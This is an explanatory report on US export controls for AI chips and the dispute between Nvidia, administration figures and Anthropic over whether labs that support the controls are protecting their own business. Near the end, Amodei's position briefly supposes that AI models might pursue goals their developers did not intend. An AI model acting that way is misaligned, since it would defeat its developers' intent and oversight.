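# Are AI developers who back chip export controls protecting their own business?

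## Chip export controls and the companies that argue about them

Chip export controls are US rules that ban or require licenses for selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes their purpose as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, whether for military or civilian use. The US government has changed the rules repeatedly since 2022, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them, and American companies have lobbied for both. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, wants to sell more of them to China, while Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, wants the sales to stop. Both companies have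 a financial stake in the outcome, so the debate is also about their motives.

### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs are good, and nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers together. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, can do thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The same chips then run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. Compute is the chip processing power available to train and run AI models. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, need so much of it that they link tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres.

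Few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia had more than 80% of the GPU market at the start of 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*), in large part because programmers have been writing software for its chips since the 2000s. AMD sells the main alternative. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the high-speed memory that sits beside the processor.

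This concentration makes the controls powerful, because a rule that binds a handful of suppliers covers almost the whole market. The United States also applies its rules to many chips made abroad, on the grounds that American technology went into them. China has its own chipmakers, led by Huawei, but they lack the best chipmaking machines.

### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for selling China any chip that reached two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise much the same. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold and relied chiefly on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations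 per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers the chip operates on. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of the time, has a TPP of about 15,800.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It scores only about 2,400, which makes it a poor chip for training, but it is good for inference because its memory is faster than the H100's.

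In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious of the rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Goldman reported that the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely, while countries already under restrictions, such as China and Russia, remained shut out. Everyone else, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced a cap on chip imports. The rule was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries. Nvidia's head of government affairs called it "sweeping overreach". In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write another. Morrison Foerster notes that for the next year and a half, companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

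In April 2025 the Trump administration went further than Biden's on one point, telling Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell even the H20 in China. This amounted to a ban, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

In December 2025 President Trump made a larger concession, saying he would let Nvidia sell China the H200. This chip is a version of the H100 with better memory and the same processing score, which is the government's own measure and is more than six times the H20's. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reports that the government's share of the revenue rose to 25%. The government formally approved the sales in January 2026, on conditions that included adequate supply for American buyers, according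 to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia still could not sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

Export policy changed direction again in November 2026, amid a scandal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that US authorities suspect the executive of spying for China and Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. While he was out, BIS issued a new rule, which took effect on 19 November.

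It mainly targets renting. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could often rent one in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

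The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these five countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being moved on to other places. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the seller reports the transaction. The rule finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

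As of early December 2026, China cannot lawfully buy Blackwell chips. It can buy H200s if the US government licenses the sale, though Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, and it can still buy weaker chips. Chinese companies can rent large amounts of advanced compute abroad only where a licence covers the chips. Smuggling continues, as Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has promised tighter controls if the US government confirms that some of the most advanced chips reached China, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

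*Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can reach, at home or abroad. It estimates that strict action against chip smuggling and compute rental, along with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold.

### The three bills

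The executive branch set all the policies described so far, and a new administration can drop them quickly, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. Three bills would write part of the policy into law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, so that officials can find diverted chips. The MATCH Act would press allies, in practice the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, and would give them 150 days to align their rules.

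Accounts of the first bill differ. The version above comes from Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Axios' *Scoop*, an earlier article on the lobbying over the bills, describes the 18 months as a congressional review period that must pass before Commerce can approve a licence. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, found that the Senate's proposed text would ban exports of certain very powerful chips, which fits Faisal's account better. Under either reading, a company that wants to sell Blackwells in China would go roughly a year and a half without sales.

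The bills are moving through Congress as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. All three cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee with support from both parties. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported, and the other two were added with it. Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. According to Faisal, the measures had needed only his approval to join the final package,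 whose text congressional leaders planned to release within days.

The three measures are close to passage but are not yet law. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects Trump will have to sign this one because he wants the military money in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group named The Alliance for Secure AI, was more guarded. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), he put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%. One reason for caution is that a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, dropped out of the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

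The AI industry is split over the bills, but not neatly between chipmakers and labs. Anthropic supports all three. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, asked Congress to strip them out. A company may not agree with every letter its trade association sends, but these memberships are a reason not to assume that all the labs want the same thing.

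### What each company sells

Nvidia sells chips, along with the networking gear and software that connect them into clusters. Every new buyer of compute is a possible customer, regardless of its country or which developer builds the best model.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. The parameters stay on computers the company controls, and customers pay a subscription or a fee based on how much text the model reads and writes. Both companies also buy enormous amounts of compute.

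Google and Amazon sell cloud computing, renting out machines in their data centres by the hour. Both also design AI chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which they use themselves and rent to others as a substitute for Nvidia's. Google is also a frontier lab that develops the Gemini models. Both companies have invested in Anthropic, which runs its models partly on their chips, so Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor.

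Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are the Chinese competitors that come up most often in the dispute. They compete largely with low prices and with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A business can install one of these models on its own machines and alter it without paying the developer. It can also rent the model from any cloud company that hosts it, and because many companies can host the same model, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the compute. The developers earn money from their own hosted versions. Alibaba also earns money from its cloud business, and it keeps some of its strongest models closed. OpenAI and Nvidia have released some open-weight models too, but a lab that makes its money by selling access to closed models has an obvious reason to dislike a good free one.

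The threat became more visible in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model rivalled or beat the leading American models on benchmarks, for what SiliconANGLE describes as a fraction of the cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that DeepSeek had tuned R1 to a short list of benchmarks and that American models remained far better.

Part of the argument over such models concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the original cost, because someone else has already paid for the work of finding good answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make small, cheap versions, but they object when competitors use ordinary paid access to distill those models, which violates the labs' terms of service.

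Distillation matters for chip policy because it lets a company with little compute gain some of the capabilities that another company used its own compute to develop. A ban on chip sales does nothing to stop distillation, but it still constrains the copying company, which needs chips to train its model and many more to serve it to customers. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027.

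### The argument and the accusation

Anthropic's main argument for the controls is that a lead in compute compounds. It argues that more compute speeds up AI research and that AI does a growing share of that research, so today's lead will grow and last. By this reasoning, selling chips to China now gives it more than the chips' own processing power.

According to Rhodium Group, Huang and others who want chip sales to China to continue see AI's role in building AI as another ordinary step in the technology's development. They think tighter controls would only lead China to make its own chips sooner. Some opponents of the controls also argue that labs such as Anthropic support them because they hurt the labs' competitors.

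## The charge, as Nvidia and administration figures make it

The accusation became a public quarrel in the spring of 2025, about two weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was to take effect. Nvidia and Microsoft had spent months pressing the Trump administration to rewrite the rule, while Anthropic wanted to keep and tighten it.

### Baby bumps and lobsters

On 29 April 2025 Anthropic filed its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) with the Commerce Department, and the next day it published a summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It made three main requests. First, it wanted a lower limit on the orders that buyers in the middle group of countries could place without a licence. The rule set that limit at about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, and a smuggler could place many orders just under it. Second, Anthropic wanted more money for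 BIS to enforce the rules. Third, it wanted to loosen the rule so that middle-group countries with secure data centres could get more chips if their governments signed anti-smuggling agreements with Washington.

To show that smuggling was a serious problem, Anthropic cited documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars and Chinese shell companies in third countries. It also said smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters".

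Nvidia's reply focused on those two details. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics are somehow smuggled" in such ways. The company also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). The spokesperson added that China has half of the world's AI researchers and experts at every level of the technology. Anthropic answered that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company". It stood by its filing and called the smuggling problem well documented.

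Both stories are true, but they are poor evidence for Anthropic's argument. The baby bump came from a 2022 case. Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* relays a Chinese customs statement that officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau to Zhuhai with 202 processors and nine smartphones. The processors were ordinary Intel chips for PCs. The lobsters came from a 2023 report that Hong Kong authorities had found 70 graphics cards in a cargo of live shellfish. Combs (2025), in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, judged that none of this hardware was nearly as powerful as the chips used for AI, and pointed out that Nvidia's Blackwell system is about the size of a car. Wccftech, which Anthropic had cited for the baby bump, later wrote that the strange smuggling cases it had covered mostly involved consumer PC hardware.

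Customs officers in China and Hong Kong caught the smugglers. These officers do not enforce American export controls, so the people they caught were presumably evading local duties or import rules. Anthropic, however, had told the Commerce Department that the smugglers were circumventing export controls.

The claim about hundreds of millions of dollars had better support. Anthropic cited Singaporean prosecutors, who alleged a $390 million fraud over servers that Anthropic said carried Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. It also cited reporting by The Information, a technology news site, on several smuggling operations that regularly handled transactions above $100 million. Anthropic's third example was weaker. It described a South Korean company that sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million between August 2020 and August 2023. That is about $230 a chip, while by Anthropic's figures an H100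 cost more than $23,000. Most of that period was also before the first controls on AI chips, in October 2022.

Later events favoured Anthropic on the main point. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He testified that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, the year of the "tall tales" statement. Chris McGuire, a critic of Nvidia's compliance record, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, a month after the "tall tales" statement, yet Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang says he did not believe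 Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

Nvidia was therefore right about the two anecdotes, and its statement did not strictly deny that large-scale smuggling took place. But by responding with mockery, Nvidia encouraged people to dismiss the whole problem, which was real. Anthropic had supported a sound claim with two bad examples, which is a kind of exaggeration, but carelessness explains it about as well as a plan to manipulate regulators does.

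Those who make the accusation of manipulation can also cite Anthropic's statement that the rule should ensure that the coming construction of AI infrastructure happened "in America and by American firms". In the same document, Anthropic described itself as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States. As a leading American lab, it would plainly benefit from a rule that favoured American firms. Anthropic justified the request on national grounds, estimating that "powerful AI" might emerge by 2027 and arguing that the first nation to build it would gain "a decisive strategic advantage".

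### One layer at another's expense

Huang describes AI as a "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom and then chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He thinks the United States should try to win every layer, and his own complaint is mostly that the controls give up the chip layer's largest foreign market to help the model layer.

Huang argued this at length with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2026 interview, *Jensen Huang*. Patel said he was undecided about the controls and was playing devil's advocate. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Patel argued that because an American lab had built such a model first, American companies had time to fix their software before China had a similar one. Huang asked why he was "causing one layer of the AI industry to lose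 an entire market" so that another could benefit. "Why are you so fixated on that AI model?" he asked. "That one company?" Later he said that giving up China, which he put at about 40% of the world's technology industry, damaged American national security "all for the benefit of one company".

Huang did not name the company in those remarks, but the two men had been discussing Anthropic. He complained that the policy benefited only one company and hurt other American companies. He did not say in this exchange that Anthropic supported the policy for the money.

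He also made a positive case for selling to China. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and China contributes more open-source software and open models than any other country. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, the company's programming platform, and tuning the same software for another chip takes a lot of work. A Chinese model developed on Nvidia chips will therefore tend to run best on Nvidia chips wherever people use it.

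Huang argued that if Chinese developers have to work on Huawei's chips, Huawei gains the advantage. The developers' models are free to download, so he expected them to spread to Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa, where buyers would want the hardware that suits those models. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek one day released a model on Huawei's chips first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said that keeping American technology in China was probably the most important geopolitical issue for the American tech industry.

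He thinks a ban also finances Huawei, because a huge market without Nvidia gives Chinese chipmakers the sales they need to grow and improve. As evidence, he cited Huawei's record year, a run of stock market listings by Chinese chip companies, and Nvidia's loss of most of its share of that market. He had made a similar argument about the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia's absence would not stop demand and that Huawei was already trying to build AI data centres in third countries. He compares this to telecommunications equipment, where he says American policy drove the US industry out of most of the world.

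Huang also says the controls gain the United States little because China already has enough compute. He argues that China has abundant energy, so it can make up for weaker chips by running more of them, and that its researchers find ways to get more from the chips they have. Other experts dispute how much compute China has.

Huang does not propose to sell China everything. He told Patel that American labs should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers, and he repeated this in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). By then his tone had softened. He referred to "earnest policy debates" over China and open models, and did not accuse the labs of anything.

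Patel objected to the case for selling by arguing that American labs already run their models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so developers cannot be very dependent on CUDA. He added that Apple and Tesla sold excellent products in China for years, and strong Chinese competitors emerged anyway. Huang replied that people can switch car brands in a day but find it hard to leave a computing platform such as x86, the processor design that has dominated PCs for decades. Each is probably right about some customers. A frontier lab can pay engineers to adapt its models to new chips, while a small company in Kenya is likely to buy whatever works without modification.

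Patel also asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in China if China could do the same work without them. Huang answered that customers without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies would buy from Nvidia today and from Huawei under a ban, but not how much a sale helps China. A bigger advantage over Huawei improves Nvidia's chances of keeping Chinese developers on CUDA, but it also means each sale adds more computing power in China. Huang more or less accepted this: "Of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" When Patel asked him to acknowledge the potential downside, he replied with the downside of conceding the chip market.

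Chinese policy also complicates the case. Huang told Stratechery he was not surprised that the Chinese government was obstructing Nvidia's sales, since it wants a Chinese industry. If that government is pushing developers off CUDA, American licences might slow the change but cannot prevent it, and Chinese policy as well as American controls contributed to Huawei's record year.

### Regulatory capture

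Nvidia's phrase about manipulating regulators describes what economists call regulatory capture, in which companies bend public rules to serve themselves. In the usual account, a large company welcomes an expensive regulation because it can afford to comply and start-ups cannot.

Huang has used the term himself. In the same March interview, he complained that policymakers in Washington were influenced by "doomers", people who warn that AI could be catastrophic. He said their alarm "helps them with their fundraising and sometimes it helps them secure regulatory capture". *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huang suggested that warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks double as a sales pitch. Neither remark was about chip exports, but the case for chip controls depends partly on AI being dangerous in the wrong hands. If the warnings are only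 marketing, that part of the case fails. Yet a warning can be both correct and good marketing. A company selling a model that can find thousands of real security flaws has reason to advertise that ability.

David Sacks, a technology investor with his own interests in AI policy, has pressed the accusation hardest from inside the administration. Most of his statements are about regulating models, and people who quote them in the argument over chips often leave that out.

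In October 2025 Sacks, then President Trump's chief AI adviser, responded to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which argued that people should take the dangers of AI seriously. Sacks said that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios' *New AI battle* describes the background as a fight over state and federal AI laws. The White House had wanted a ten-year block on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed that plan as "too blunt" and then backed a major AI bill in California. Chip exports were not part of the dispute.

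By 27 March 2026 Sacks had left that job and become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, he did mention chips. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, quotes him as saying of Anthropic, "They do want a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". He said companies would need permission to release new models "or to sell GPUs anywhere in the world".

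This was a fair description of much of what Anthropic had requested. In its 2025 filing, Anthropic called a global licensing requirement "crucial" to keeping chips out of the wrong hands. But Sacks overstated the burden, because the AI Diffusion Rule exempted close allies and small orders from other countries. Anthropic did want to narrow the exemption for small orders.

Sacks then allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than from a wish to shut out future competitors. He still counted the result as regulatory capture because, he said, it "plays into the hands of the big companies" and puts up barriers that new companies cannot overcome. On this definition, capture depends on who benefits from a rule, so a company can be guilty of it even if it sincerely believes its own arguments.

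His explanation of the benefit fits model approval rules better than chip export controls. If every new model needed government approval, the requirement would burden every American developer, especially the smallest. With chip controls, whoever ships the chips abroad needs the licence. An American start-up that wants to compete with Anthropic can buy H200s without one, and may find them easier to get if fewer go to China. The companies that lose access are foreign, so any protection Anthropic gets from chip controls is mainly protection from Chinese labs.

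Sacks's later statements returned to the regulation of models. On 17 July 2026, while still co-chair of the council, he responded to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, which had beaten the best available models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of web programming at roughly 40% lower cost. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he praised Trump's "pro-export vision" and warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". The reference to exports suggests that he had chips partly in mind, but the controls he criticised in detail were bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

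In August David Sacks repeated the accusation on *All-In*, again about models. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes him as the former AI czar by then. Gavin Baker, an investor, told the programme that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the story himself, but a second-hand report from unnamed people is weak evidence of anyone's motives. In the argument that followed, Sacks said that a licensing agency for AI, "a DMV for AI", would delay models awaiting approval while China raced ahead. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks thought it "too powerful to centralize". The administration Sacks advised had itself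 temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

Of these four statements, only the March one plainly makes the accusation about chips. Sacks also does not speak for the whole government on exports, since the administration tightened the controls in November.

Commentators outside government have applied the charge to chips more directly. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), accused Anthropic of begging for government intervention to serve "its own selfish interests" and cited the export controls as evidence.

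### Protection from foreign competitors

Milton Mueller, an academic who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a version of the charge that fits chip controls better than Sacks's does. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, written in November 2026 just after Nvidia had reinstated Huang, he complained that the scandal had crowded out the question of whether the controls were wise. He said nobody was discussing how the controls were linked to lobbying by "a few big American companies, who want protection from foreign competitors". He blamed the policy's survival on "corporate rent-seeking" (making money by influencing policy rather than by producing something better) and on the "delusions" of politicians who think the United States can control the spread of digital technology alone.

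Unlike Nvidia, Mueller has no obvious stake in chip sales. His accusation is part of a broader argument for open markets. He says the controls rest on three false premises: that AI is a weapon and its development an arms race, that the United States can use its power over semiconductors to stunt China's digital sector, and that it will keep its lead by restricting access to the products in which it is ahead.

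Mueller argues that AI is an information technology with mostly civilian uses, not a weapon. He accepts that it can help an army, but says faster chips do not give their owner dominance over everyone else. He compares the controls with American restrictions on exporting cryptography in the 1990s. The government treated encryption as a weapon until businesses and campaigners forced it to back down, which Mueller credits with a safer internet and American leadership in the market for digital certificates. He also rejects the idea of an AI race because he sees no finish line. He expects AI to improve for decades, as computers and networks did, while companies gain and lose market share. He traces the talk of a race to a "fantasy" that an all-powerful superintelligence will appear and that America must build it first.

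His case against the usefulness of the controls is close to Huang's. China wants to make its own chips. It launched a $47 billion fund to support this in May 2024, and it discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's products. He argues that when Washington cuts those companies off from the best American chips, it pushes them toward Chinese ones, as Beijing already wants.

The comparison with cryptography is weak because governments can restrict chips in a way they could never restrict encryption. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, whereas encryption is software and mathematics that anyone can copy for free once it is public. Mueller may still be right in his broader objection that chip controls do more harm than good. On the companies' motives, he calls the links between lobbying and policy "obvious". The lobbying is public, but it doesn't by itself show whether the companies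 lobby because they want protection.

### Three claims in one

The critics usually state the self-interest charge as a single accusation, but it contains three claims:

1. The labs gain from chip export controls.
2. That gain is the reason the labs support them.
3. The reasons that the labs give in public are false or inflated.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a company that builds flood barriers gains when a city buys them. Its owner may lobby the council purely to win the contract, or because her house is by the river. The river may be about to flood whatever her motive.

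The critics also differ in which of the three claims they make. Nvidia made the second and third in May 2025, when it accused Anthropic of telling tall tales to manipulate regulators. Huang's complaint to Patel was mainly about gain. Sacks claimed gain in March 2026 but explicitly left the motive open. Mueller makes all three claims, although he attributes the false premises to Washington in general as much as to the labs.

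Huang and Mueller's claim that Anthropic gains from the controls is hard to reconcile with their other claims. Huang insists that China already has plenty of compute, and Mueller thinks the controls are backfiring. If the controls hardly slow Chinese labs, they can't protect Anthropic very much, and if they do slow Moonshot and DeepSeek enough to make Anthropic richer, they are doing at least part of what the government designed them to do.

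There are two plausible ways for the controls to benefit Anthropic and still fail to contain China. They could hold Chinese labs back for a few years, long enough for Anthropic to profit, but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Or a chip shortage could hurt Chinese labs more in business than in research, because serving millions of customers can take far more compute than training one good model. Anthropic would then face weaker competition, while the Chinese government could still have a model good enough for its purposes. Huang comes closest to the first when he warns that a ban gives Huawei room to grow.

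It is harder to establish why a company supports chip controls than whether it gains from them, because a company that wants to protect its profits and one that fears a Chinese lead would both ask for controls. Evidence about motive has to come from cases where the two aims conflict, such as a policy that would make the country safer but cost the lab money. Sacks's allowance that Anthropic might be acting from ideology shows how little can be inferred from the request for controls alone.

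The labs' motives have no bearing on whether their reasons are true, and some of those reasons may be true while others are false. In 2025 Anthropic was right that chip smuggling was a serious problem, but wrong to cite stories of chips hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and packed with live lobsters as evidence that smugglers were evading export controls.

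## The reply, as the labs make it

Dario Amodei gave his fullest answer to the self-interest charge in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026. The immediate dispute was about open-weight models, but he also listed what he wants the US government to do about China, starting with chip controls.

### The letter Anthropic did not sign

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had alarmed both Washington and Silicon Valley. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese labs it suspected of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft's copy has more than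 200 signatures.

The signatories argued that open-weight models save start-ups and universities from paying the prices charged for frontier models, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let outsiders find and fix flaws. They admitted that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are released, but thought prohibition was the wrong response. They also defended distillation as a common technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying. The letter does not mention China or chip exports.

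Google, OpenAI and SpaceX were missing at first but signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that hadn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* collected the reactions. David Sacks wrote that Anthropic would not stop "until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, thought Anthropic hadn't signed because open models threaten its business. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model developer 01.AI, found the missing name more interesting than the ones on the list. Amodei published his post late that Monday.

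### Two fears and three measures

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has. That government could then use the AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people more thoroughly than any state can today. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether the model's weights are open or whether American businesses use it. The most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security.

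His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will pursue goals their developers did not intend. He does think open weights may add to this risk, whichever country they come from. Safeguards on an open-weight model are hard to maintain, and nobody can recall the model after release.

He argues that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would address neither fear. The Chinese army would still have its own models, and the ban would be unlikely to affect terrorists because it would apply only to legitimate American companies. He accepts that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says "that has never been my goal".

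Instead he asked for three measures:

1. The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should act against smuggling and other workarounds. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute, and China cannot make enough chips itself. Amodei concludes that it cannot overtake the United States without American chips.
2. It should deter distillation on an industrial scale. He says this lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier.
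3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks China might cooperate on this, because it too has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

Amodei gives four replies to the self-interest charge in the post and in earlier statements. He says that he fears military power and repression no matter who sells the models, that a measure aimed purely at competitors would look different, that he has long held this position, and that officials of both parties share it.

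### Fear of the Chinese state

Amodei explained the military danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He wrote that today's dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit, he argued, because it could run millions of armed drones, or read all of a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. He put the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of worries because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He also put AI companies further down the list, and said this was "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

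On this view, the commercial success of Chinese labs hardly matters. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, Amodei wrote that he saw DeepSeek as a company that answers to an authoritarian government, not as an adversary. He added in a footnote that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still benefit from AI in science and medicine.

That distinction cannot be built into a chip ban, because the same chips can train a model for drones, help design a drug or serve Moonshot's customers. In the same essay Amodei preferred a "unipolar world", in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful models. If the controls led to such a world, Anthropic would have no Chinese competitor at the frontier. In the July post he concedes that banning Chinese models would protect American labs. He does not say that chip controls would too, but it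 follows from his claim that China needs American chips to build better models than America's. So the fear he describes does not rule out a commercial motive.

He also told an interviewer in January 2026 that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a site that summarises technology interviews. If so, Anthropic had little to gain from protection at the time, but he was speaking six months before Kimi K3 appeared.

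### What plain protection would look like

Amodei's rejection of the ban is the best evidence for him in the post. Kimi K3 was already free to download, and American cloud companies could run it on chips they already owned. A ban on its use could have taken it off American servers, whereas chip controls could at most slow Moonshot's next model. If Anthropic mainly wanted to keep American customers away from cheap Chinese models, its chief executive was publicly opposing the most effective way to do it.

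Amodei gave up little by making this argument, however. Most of the largest American technology companies had already opposed restrictions on open weights. Anthropic also counts start-ups, which benefit from cheap models, among its most important customers. And he spoke up only after days of criticism.

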